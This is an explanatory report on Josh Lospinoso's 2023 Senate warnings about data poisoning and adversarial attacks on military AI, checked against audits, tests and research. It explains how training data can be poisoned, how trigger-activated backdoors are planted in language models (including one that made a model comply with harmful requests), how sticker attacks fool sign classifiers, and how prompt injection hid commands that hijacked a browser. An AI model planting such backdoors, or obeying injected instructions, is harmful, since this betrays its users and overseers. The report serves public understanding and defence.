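# Josh Lospinoso's warnings about data poisoning and adversarial attacks on military AI

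## Who is Josh Lospinoso, and what did he tell the Senate?

Josh Lospinoso is a former US Army cyber officer and a co-founder of Shift5, a company that sells data-collection and security systems for military vehicles, aircraft and trains. In April 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that two security weaknesses in AI models need attention before anyone deploys the models broadly. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The other is the adversarial attack, in which an attacker designs an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. He discussed both again in an interview with the Associated Press soon afterwards.

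Lospinoso gave both warnings briefly, in reply to questions. His prepared testimony instead covered the data inside American weapon systems (aircraft, ships and vehicles, together with their onboard computers) and how easily an attacker could break into those systems.

### From Army hacking tools to Shift5

Lospinoso graduated from West Point in 2009 and was a Rhodes Scholar. He spent more than a decade writing hacking tools for the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's network operations, according to *Insider Q&A*, the Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek. Lospinoso led teams that built dozens of these tools, some of them for the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, according to Mitchell's *Josh Lospinoso*, a short profile for the trade site DefenseScoop. He also co-founded RedOwl Analytics,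 whose software looked for insider threats, or people who abuse their legitimate access. Raytheon bought the company in 2017.

He started Shift5 the next year with two colleagues, James Correnti and Michael Weigand. The idea came from government work. The annual defence law for fiscal year 2016, passed in 2015, had ordered the Pentagon to assess the cyber vulnerabilities of its weapon systems one by one. Lospinoso later told the Senate that he and his colleagues had spent considerable time on such assessments and had come away deeply unsettled. He wrote that mobile phones looked like fortresses compared with the weapon systems.

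Lospinoso was still Shift5's chief executive when he testified. On 26 January 2026, Shift5 (2026) announced that he was leaving day-to-day management to Toby Magsig, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, and would stay on as founder and board member. The company made Magsig's appointment permanent on 23 June (Shift5, *Toby Magsig confirmed as President and CEO*, 2026). It appears to have announced no change in Lospinoso's role since.

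### The hearing of 19 April 2023

The Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity wanted to know which private-sector AI developments might benefit the Department of Defense. Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired the hearing, with Mike Rounds of South Dakota as ranking member, and it lasted an hour and a quarter. The committee's transcript is titled *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

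Two other witnesses testified alongside Lospinoso. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that manages several research centres for the federal government. He had also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and companies. Manchin had also hoped to hear from Scale AI about how it manages the data used in models, but the company was unavailable that day.

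Rounds raised the security of AI itself before any witness spoke. He called AI a "new attack surface", meaning a new set of points where an attacker can try to affect a system, and asked how companies protect their data stores and algorithms. Lospinoso did not address that question in his opening remarks.

### "AI ready" weapons and the case for data

In his written statement in *Outside perspectives to inform understanding of the state of Artificial Intelligence*, Lospinoso claimed that most major weapon systems are not "AI ready" and that the Pentagon cannot solve those systems' cybersecurity problems without AI.

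The first claim is based on how little of their own data weapon systems keep. An aircraft's electronic components constantly exchange data over wiring that Lospinoso compared to a nervous system. Models can learn only from stored data, and by his account no weapon system in 2018 stored anything close to all of it. The Pentagon therefore lacks the data to train models that would predict part failures or detect intruders. Even the data it does collect must be cleaned and labelled before a model can use it, work that he said takes up 90% of a data scientist's time.

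Part of the obstacle is ownership. In his written statement, Lospinoso mentioned contracts that prevent the department from extracting data from its own machines. At the hearing, he told Senator Gary Peters more bluntly that the biggest defence contractors lock up the data so that they can sell further products on top of the platform. He wanted Congress to require that every major weapon system collect and share its data, and to pay for existing products instead of further study.

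His second claim concerned the special-purpose computers on military platforms. A single platform may hold dozens or hundreds of them. Many platforms now connect to satellites or to other platforms, and nearly all connect to maintenance laptops, although the designers of some older systems assumed those systems would never connect to outside networks. Replacing the electronics would take too long and cost too much, so the remaining option is to monitor their traffic. Lospinoso called this the first step, but there is far too much traffic for people to monitor. He therefore proposed using a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to separate normal messages from malicious ones. The classifier also needs data to learn from, so both halves of his statement end with a request for data.

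Old platforms are also easy to take over from within because their designers assumed they would be isolated. If nobody outside can reach the internal network, every message on it must come from a part the manufacturer installed, so components don't need to verify the sender. Lospinoso calls these "complete trust" systems, in contrast to the "zero trust" that office networks now aim for, where every request must be verified. (The Senate transcript reads "blind faith architectures"; the version of his remarks that Shift5 published under the same title, Lospinoso (2023), reads "complete-trust architectures".) Complete trust works until one part acquires a connection to the outside. In 2015 researchers got into an internet-connected component of a Jeep Cherokee, moved from there to the internal network that links the car's control units, and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes.

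### The 2018 audit behind the argument

The Jeep is one of the illustrations in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the study Lospinoso relied on most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, worked on the study from July 2017 to October 2018. Its auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials, including staff from nine major programme offices. GAO chose the nine to cover every service and says that no one can generalise from them. Most of the systems were still under development. The public report names none of the systems and makes no recommendations.

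Even so, the central finding was that nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could defeat its mission. The testers seldom needed advanced methods. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords that nobody had changed. On one system the internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's login off the network and use it. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had reported.

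Operators often didn't notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another forced a system to reboot, but its users didn't suspect an attack because the system frequently crashed unexpectedly.

GAO thought these results understated the problem, since most tests lasted days or weeks, imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and left out whole categories of component. Some programme officials thought they overstated it, and complained that testers received more information than a real enemy would have. The testers replied that a real enemy has months or years to find that information.

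GAO's findings give strong independent support to Lospinoso's claim that American weapon systems were badly exposed. They are weaker evidence about the old, fielded platforms that worried him most, because the tests mainly covered new systems, whose makers could still repair a flaw before delivery. GAO did conclude that the Pentagon probably has a whole generation of systems designed without adequate thought for cybersecurity, but it based that conclusion on interviews and the history of Pentagon policy. The newest tests were also more than five years old by the time of the hearing. Lospinoso told the senators that there had been "disconcertingly little progress" since, which he blamed on missing money and requirements, citing conversations with programme managers, but he offered no newer test results.

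The audit only partly supports the claim that the problem can't be solved without AI. The unchanged passwords and unrepaired flaws it found call for ordinary diligence. In some tests, operators had the data but didn't use it. Intrusion-detection software correctly flagged the testers, but it showed a warning so constantly that operators had stopped looking, and nobody read the logs that recorded the attack. This can be read as an argument for Lospinoso's classifier, which is meant to pick the few real alarms out of the many. It is equally a reason to doubt that collecting more data will help much unless someone is ready to act on it.

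### What Shift5 stood to gain

Lospinoso had a direct financial interest in his recommendations. A company profile on the start-up listing site FounderLodge (2022) describes Shift5's products as fitting onto existing platforms and collecting and enriching data from all their electronic components, which is very close to what he urged Congress to require on every major weapon system. His statement, on Shift5 letterhead, also told the senators that certified hardware for the job was already available and that the military had equipped a first full fleet the year before, but it did not identify whose hardware it was. Government ownership of the data would also help a company like Shift5, which could then work on an aircraft without the original manufacturer's consent.

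Shift5 has grown since. Washington Technology's *Shift5 hires former L3Harris exec as interim CEO* put its unclassified revenue as a prime contractor at about $11.3 million over the twelve months to January 2026, with 91% coming from the Air Force. The company raised $75 million from investors in September 2025 and has announced a five-year Army contract worth $99 million.

None of this shows that he was wrong. He knew how exposed the platforms were because he had studied them for the government, and it is normal to start a company to fix a problem you have found. But his commercial interest is a good reason to check which of his claims have independent support. GAO supports his claim that weapon systems are vulnerable. At this hearing, his claim that solutions already exist and lack only funding rested on his own word as a supplier. His warnings about attacks on AI are less tied to his business,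 because Shift5 describes a product that monitors vehicles and doesn't mention protecting AI models from tampering.

### Where the warnings about AI came in

Neither Lospinoso's written statement nor his opening remarks mention data poisoning or adversarial attacks. He came closest when he wrote that AI is only as good as its training data and that getting this wrong could endanger soldiers, but he was referring to incomplete or dirty data, not to tampering by an enemy.

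Lospinoso raised data poisoning and adversarial attacks in response to Manchin's first question. The senator said Congress had let the internet grow without guardrails and had been arguing about the consequences ever since, and he asked what the country could do differently with AI. Lospinoso answered third, in about 250 words. He accepted the comparison, saying that engineers built the internet to share information and thought about security later, and that the country now spends hundreds of billions of dollars making up for it. He said AI offered a chance to avoid the same mistake. He then called data poisoning "a huge problem" and gave two examples of adversarial attacks: a few dots that make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light, and impostors who fool fingerprint readers. He said the panel would probably discuss both threats later.

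Lospinoso returned to data poisoning and adversarial attacks at length only once, when Rounds asked about China's use of data on its own citizens. This time he said the United States should look into using these techniques offensively, to degrade an opponent's AI. Near the end of the hearing, he mentioned the "brittleness" of current models as a reason to keep human pilots in aircraft. When Peters asked the witnesses for their top investment priorities, Lospinoso chose the cybersecurity of weapon systems, the theme of his prepared text, and called it the biggest asymmetric threat the country faced.

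The Associated Press interview is the other main source for Lospinoso's views, and the only one in which he explains data poisoning in more than a sentence. The interviewer begins by telling him that he had testified about two principal threats to AI, theft and data poisoning. But at the hearing, Matheny was the one who repeatedly warned about model theft, the copying of trained models without permission. Lospinoso had said that guarding models was worth trying but would help only temporarily, because the underlying knowledge gets out through academic papers, and that data was the advantage a country could keep. He did not correct the interviewer, at least in the edited text that SecurityWeek carries. He also said in the interview that securing existing weapon systems should come first, since they would be "profoundly vulnerable" even if nobody ever added AI to them.

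Manchin had asked all three witnesses to send written proposals within 30 to 60 days. If Lospinoso sent one, it does not seem to be public. The committee's page for the hearing, *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023), has the three prepared statements and the transcript, and no printed hearing record with follow-up answers appears to be available elsewhere. Lospinoso does not seem to have discussed attacks on AI models in any other article, talk or interview, though he may have done so on a podcast he has hosted, *Planes, Trains & Tanks*.

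## What attacks did he warn about, and how do they work?

In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Lospinoso called data poisoning and adversarial attacks the "two frontiers" in the security of AI models. He explained poisoning in one sentence, then moved on to his examples and never defined an adversarial attack.

Lospinoso's pairing of data poisoning with adversarial attacks is conventional. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, sets out a common vocabulary for such attacks. It lists poisoning and "evasion", the usual technical name for adversarial attacks, among the most widely studied and effective.

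Data poisoning and adversarial attacks differ in when the attacker acts. Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the model itself, while an adversarial attack comes later and changes only the input. Lospinoso blurred this distinction in the Associated Press interview, where he called poisoning "digital disinformation" and said that adversaries could do great harm if they could "craft the data that AI-enabled technologies see". A model receives data both in training and in use, so his sentence covers both attacks. His example, the Microsoft chatbot Tay, doesn't clarify the difference, because Tay kept learning from its conversations. Most models are trained before they are used, so the two attacks require different defences. A developer who controls every source of training data is well protected against poisoning, but not against a crafted input once the model is in use.

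In the interview carried by SecurityWeek, Lospinoso used the phrase "new frontier of securing AI algorithms", his nearest equivalent to Senator Rounds's "new attack surface".

### Poisoning a simple alarm

An alarm on a ship's engine might learn what is normal from 100 past readings and sound when a new reading is more than 5 above their average. If the readings average 10, the alarm sounds above 15. An attacker could slip ten false readings of 30 into the records. The 110 readings would then add up to 1,300 and average about 11.8, so the alarm would sound only above 16.8. A reading of 16 would no longer set it off, even though the alarm's code is unchanged and its arithmetic is correct.

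The owner could easily miss this. The alarm still sounds at 20, so a quick test would find nothing wrong. Discarding unusual readings would stop this attacker, but another attacker could still get a 16 through by adding 34 false readings of 14, each too low to set off the original alarm.

The classifier that Lospinoso proposed for weapon systems would learn from recorded traffic, much as the alarm learns from readings. If an intruder were already active on a platform during recording, the model could learn to treat the intruder's messages as normal. This is plausible, since one team of Pentagon testers worked inside a weapon system for weeks before anyone noticed. Lospinoso did not apply his warning to his own proposal at the hearing or in the interview.

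More data would help the alarm's owner. With 1,000 genuine readings, ten false ones raise the average only to about 10.2, and a reading of 16 sets off the alarm again. The attacker would need 100 false readings to have the same effect as before. The effect on this alarm depends on the share of the data that is false, and researchers long assumed the same was true of poisoning large AI models. That assumption was reassuring, because even a tiny share of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

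### Backdoors

The poisoned alarm performs slightly worse all the time. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a trigger the attacker chose is present.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign carried a special sticker. A customer who paid someone else to train such a model, or downloaded a finished one, would test it on ordinary pictures without the sticker and find that it performed as well as the best available. After the researchers retrained the model for a different task, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

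Language models are an obvious target for backdoors because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker's share of the training text matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

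One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well it worked.

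Clean data diluted the poison in the alarm example because every genuine engine reading pulls the average back towards 10. It doesn't dilute a backdoor in the same way, probably because a clean document without the trigger phrase gives the model no evidence about what should follow that phrase, so it mostly leaves the planted association intact. Clean data can even help the attacker. Working with small models, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves could create a backdoor once clean, contrasting examples were added.

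Souly and colleagues' results have important limits. They tested only simple backdoors, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial developers apply later. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model is also small compared with today's leading systems.

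An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. That is plausible for a model that learns from the web, but for one that learns from an aircraft's own recordings, the attacker would need access to the aircraft, the stored data or the people who label it. The study therefore supports Lospinoso's warning most strongly for models trained on public text, and he didn't say which kind of model he meant.

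### How a tiny change can fool a model

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is the easiest model to fool on paper. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or -0.1. Each input is the brightness of a point in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the total is above zero, the classifier reports a stop sign. One picture scores 0.6.

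An attacker now changes the brightness of every point by 0.01, darkening points with positive weights and brightening points with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to -0.4. The classifier no longer detects a stop sign, though a person would struggle to see any difference in the picture.

This works because the changes all push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore work well despite dirt, glare and camera noise, pass every ordinary test, and still fail when someone picks the changes deliberately.

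*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how many small changes to an input can add up to a wrong answer. In a linear model, the score moves by the size of the shift to each input times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, so a shift too small to notice can do more damage as the number of inputs grows. Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers build them that way to make training easier. They tested the idea by using it to generate adversarial inputs with little computation. On pictures of handwritten digits, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes in that test were large, at a quarter of the full brightness range, but people could still read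 the digits.

Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the main cause. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it as one of the most widely accepted explanations, but points to experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have the weakness. A rival explanation is that models rely on patterns that do help to distinguish categories but are easy to disturb. Researchers have supported this explanation by training a classifier only on adversarial examples. The arithmetic above still holds for a linear classifier, but how much of the weakness in neural networks it explains is disputed.

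An attacker has to know the model's weights to choose the changes exactly. Without them, the attacker can design the input against a substitute model and hope that it fools the real one too. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models often misclassify the same adversarial example. Lospinoso's stop sign example depends on this working outside the laboratory, and their observation doesn't establish how often it does.

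### The stop sign and the green light

Lospinoso referred to "sensational videos" for his dotted stop sign example but named no study. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this type and did come with videos. However, it used black and white stickers that looked like graffiti, and the classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, not a green light. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) does use dots, but on a sticker placed on the camera instead of the sign. Lospinoso may have combined several demonstrations. The discrepancy makes little difference for road safety, because either misreading could lead a car to drive through the stop sign.

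A car sees a sign from changing distances and angles, so Eykholt and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs. They photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and the classifier read every picture as Speed Limit 45. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read a sign with similar stickers as Speed Limit 80 in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

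These were easy targets, though. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew all the weights. They also cropped each picture by hand around the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the success rates fell to about 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the German one. A real car can't rely on hand cropping, so it needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a 2017 test in which the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the day, while Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack did work on detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs.

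The broadest test on commercial cars came after Lospinoso's testimony. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried three published attacks on them, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They wanted the car to miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign rather than mistake it for something else. Since they couldn't inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers to fool two substitute AI models.

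They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, three times each. Only two combinations ever worked, and they worked every time. Both were against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the inventors of the three attacks tested them on unfamiliar research models.

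Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers hid the sign for a full minute. A sticker then has to work throughout the approach, because one correct detection is enough to defeat it. But memory can't be the full explanation, because the one car the stickers worked on has it, and no attack worked on the car without it. Memory can also help an attacker who wants a car to register a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

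The tests were limited to 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and three runs cannot rule out an attack that works occasionally. Still, the tests are the best available check on Lospinoso's example. Stickers can reliably defeat some commercial systems, including one from a leading brand, but most of the attacks failed on most of the cars. A senator who took the example literally would have overestimated how dependable the trick is.

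Lospinoso said even less about fingerprint readers, only that "a couple of modifications" can get an impostor past them. If he meant a fake finger that copies someone's print, that isn't quite an adversarial input, because the reader correctly matches a pattern it should accept. Eykholt and colleagues mention a closer parallel, in which researchers fooled face recognition systems by printing a pattern on eyeglass frames.

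His example in the interview is more relevant to military networks. He said hackers use AI to try to get past email filters and malware detectors, and that this is called "adversarial AI". The term is confusing because it implies that the attacker is the one using AI. A message reworded to get past a filter is an adversarial input whether a person or a program reworded it.

### Model theft

Unlike poisoning and adversarial attacks, model theft leaves the victim's model working as before. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, which a thief may copy. A thief who can't access the file may be able to send the model many queries and train an imitation on its answers, a method called model extraction.

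Stealing a model can still lead to an adversarial attack, because a copy reveals the weights and lets the thief test inputs in private. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full access to their classifiers partly because an attacker might reconstruct a car's model by extraction.

Matheny raised the threat of model theft at the hearing, although the Associated Press interviewer attributed it to Lospinoso. In his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) urged the Pentagon to require strong cybersecurity in its contracts with AI developers so that nobody could steal their large models. At the hearing he added that he was deeply worried about AI helping someone develop cyber or biological weapons, most likely with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

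Lospinoso thinks guarding models only buys time because the knowledge gets out through academic papers anyway. That is a good argument about methods but a weaker one about trained models. A paper can explain how to build a model without including the billions of numbers that training produced, so a rival who reads it still has to find the data and pay for the computing. Someone who steals the file containing those numbers can skip both steps and still get some of the benefit of the data, because much of what was useful in it is now in the model.

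## Has the evidence borne out his warning that AI is fielded before it is secured?

The evidence partly bears out Lospinoso's warning. The US military is adopting AI faster than it can check whether an enemy could corrupt or fool it, which is close to what he feared. But no public case appears to involve an enemy corrupting or fooling a military model in the field. A strike that killed about 120 children in Iran in 2026 raised hard questions about military AI, though press reports attribute it to old intelligence and haste, not sabotage.

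In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Lospinoso described a habit of putting functionality first and security second, and warned against repeating with AI what had happened with the internet. In an interview carried by SecurityWeek, he said that a product rushed to market often "catches fire", meaning that it gets hacked, fails or does unintended damage. This is a loose test of his warning, because almost any AI failure would meet it, including one with no attacker.

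Lospinoso thinks weapon systems make the problem worse because they are already so insecure that adding AI to them is "building on top of a house of cards". Even a well-protected model would be of little use there, because an intruder who controlled an aircraft's internal network could send it false readings without tampering with the model.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who did not think security had to come first, urged the Pentagon at the hearing to give AI to operational users as early as possible and improve it from there. He also told Manchin that people learn at least as much from trying to break a system as from trying to protect it. Early fielding has some merit because some flaws only show up in use, but it works best for flaws that are easy to notice, and a backdoor in a weapon might go undetected until a war.

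The comparison with the internet is also a little unfair to AI researchers, who looked for weaknesses before AI was widely deployed. Goodfellow and colleagues published their explanation of adversarial inputs in 2014. Despite this early warning, Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*, reported Matheny's estimate that less than one percent of the money going into AI addressed its security weaknesses.

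### Attacks outside the laboratory

When the Associated Press asked Lospinoso whether data poisoning was happening, he answered, "We are not seeing it broadly." His one example was Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users conspired to send it abusive messages, it began posting inflammatory ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Tay is an imperfect example of poisoning. Users got some of its worst posts by telling it to repeat after them, which may not have required any change to the model. The damage was also obvious, so Microsoft could act at once, whereas a military enemy would want a corrupted model to appear to work normally. Tay better supports Lospinoso's warning that AI is fielded before it is secured, because Microsoft let strangers teach a chatbot in public and was not ready for what they taught it.

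The most disputed case since then is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time when asked about them. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding its material to AI models, a practice some researchers call "grooming".

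Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later that year in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found false claims in about 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in about 8%. They thought the more likely cause was a shortage of reliable pages on some obscure questions, which leaves a chatbot with little else to cite. The two tests used different chatbots and questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

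Neither test shows that anyone poisoned a model. A chatbot that links to a recent article probably found it through a live web search. In that case, its training data may be untouched, and the article is closer to an adversarial input. Someone would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off to tell poisoning from search results. The network's owners could be influencing chatbots by either method.

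Language models have a related weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Marine Corps Times reported warnings from current and former officers that enemies are likely to use prompt injection to steal files or bias decisions. The successful attacks in the article were researchers' demonstrations on commercial products. In one, a file about horses contained hidden commands, and OpenAI's browser replied "Trust No AI" instead of analysing the file. The Army had also taken a precaution by awarding contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that restricts which Army data a chatbot can reach. This is some evidence against Lospinoso's warning, because the Army introduced the restriction along with the chatbots.

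The Army's own warning about poisoning, in 2024, was not based on an incident either. Jennifer Swanson, then deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, told a conference that she did not think the Army's data was poisoned at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She was worried about poisoning in a war with a near-equal enemy. She did call every commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today", but she seems to have used the word for ordinary misinformation as well as sabotage.

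Others who have written about the military threat also rely on hypothetical cases. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes how target-recognition systems might mistake friendly forces for enemies and how supply software might neglect critical deliveries. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, announced a programme on the threat. The programme summary, DARPA's *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings.

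This silence is hard to interpret, because armed forces have strong reasons to keep a successful attack secret and the victim of a skillful one might not notice it. Still, Lospinoso's cautious 2023 answer remains a fair description of what is publicly known.

### How well the Pentagon tests its weapons

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people buying them. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office rated 12 systems for survivability, which covers physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and attributed the failures mainly to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, as survivable.

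This looks more encouraging than the "disconcertingly little progress" Lospinoso complained of, but 12 systems is a small sample. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more would pass by chance about 12% of the time. Lospinoso had also excluded new weapons from his complaint, telling Peters that the country was making "great progress" on those. DOT&E's results, like those of the 2018 audit, are weak evidence about the old platforms.

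The ratings also depend on the quality of the tests. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In some cases a service had fielded the system early without operational testing. In others, testers had to stay off certain networks. The proportions are similar to those of the previous nine years, so a rush to field AI can't be the main cause of the testing gaps. The totals do not separate systems that use AI from those that don't.

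DOT&E now has fewer people to do this work. On 30 June 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon's effort to field weapons faster could outpace the office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programmes on a fast-track route that bypasses traditional purchasing steps. But staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth" of its oversight, including on that route, according to a GAO passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

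### Testing the AI itself

Finding no way into a weapon's network doesn't show whether a sticker would fool its camera. Swanson said the Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how to secure AI as they develop and update it, and hardly any had an answer. Conventional software always gives the same output for the same input, she said, but AI may not, and a model that keeps learning in the field can change after passing its tests.

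Pentagon testers have acknowledged that they are not fully equipped to evaluate AI. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from USD(R&E), the office that oversees testing during development, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that DOT&E lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating weapons against new technologies, including AI.

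The Pentagon has not ignored the problem, though. DOT&E stepped up its work on assessing AI in fiscal 2023 because it expected AI to reach military commands. Volunteers in a Pentagon red-teaming exercise found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases in language models meant to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice, according to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The military was still trying out the models, which is when Lospinoso wanted people to look for weaknesses. But the total mixes vulnerabilities with biases, so it's a poor measure of how many weaknesses an attacker could use.

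DARPA's first large effort against adversarial attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). *GARD*, DARPA's summary of the programme, describes attacks that require less and less knowledge of the target and increasingly withstand defences. According to the Pentagon's budget documents, existing defences were brittle because their designers focused on one attack at a time and tested the defences poorly. GARD's researchers therefore developed new defences and shared methods for testing defences, and DARPA (2021) released the test environment, datasets and tools to the public.

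By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of this work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the department, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, called the defences state of the art and gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. He gave no figures for how often the defences stop such a trick, and there seems to be no public information on whether any fielded weapon uses them. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending.

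Its successor in spirit, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attack. DARPA wants a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic conditions and find out which methods work. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. According to DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025), the hypothesis is that a red team combining physical tricks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare will assess these systems better than a team without those tools.

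Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, thinks security work has focused too much on the model. He told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the communication links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) accordingly lets red teams break in through the surrounding software, as long as the attack degrades the AI's output. This fits Lospinoso's house of cards comparison, since hacking an insecure platform may be the easiest way to fool the model.

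Bastian described a two-year schedule: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, similar exercises with drones, and finally a write-up of the lessons. DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, but its $3.9 million contract with the defence company BAE Systems did not come until February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so the work could run until spring 2028. No results seem to be public yet.

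### Is adoption outrunning the tests?

The machines that SABER is meant to attack are already on their way to soldiers. In January 2026, before the BAE contract, DARPA declared its software for driving vehicles off-road ready for transfer to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). In demonstrations for the Army and Marine Corps, vehicles had used the software to cross rough ground without GPS or a prepared map. Those demonstrations were a demanding test of whether the software works, but not of whether someone could trick it.

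By October the Army was testing armed autonomous robots at Fort Knox that can find targets and coordinate attacks, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026). Lospinoso had told the Associated Press three years earlier that AI was nowhere near ready to make decisions in a lethal weapon system. Testing the robots is not the same as fielding them, and tests ought to expose problems. But SABER's red teams may not finish until 2028, so the Pentagon could well have to decide on machines like these before it has the teams' findings.

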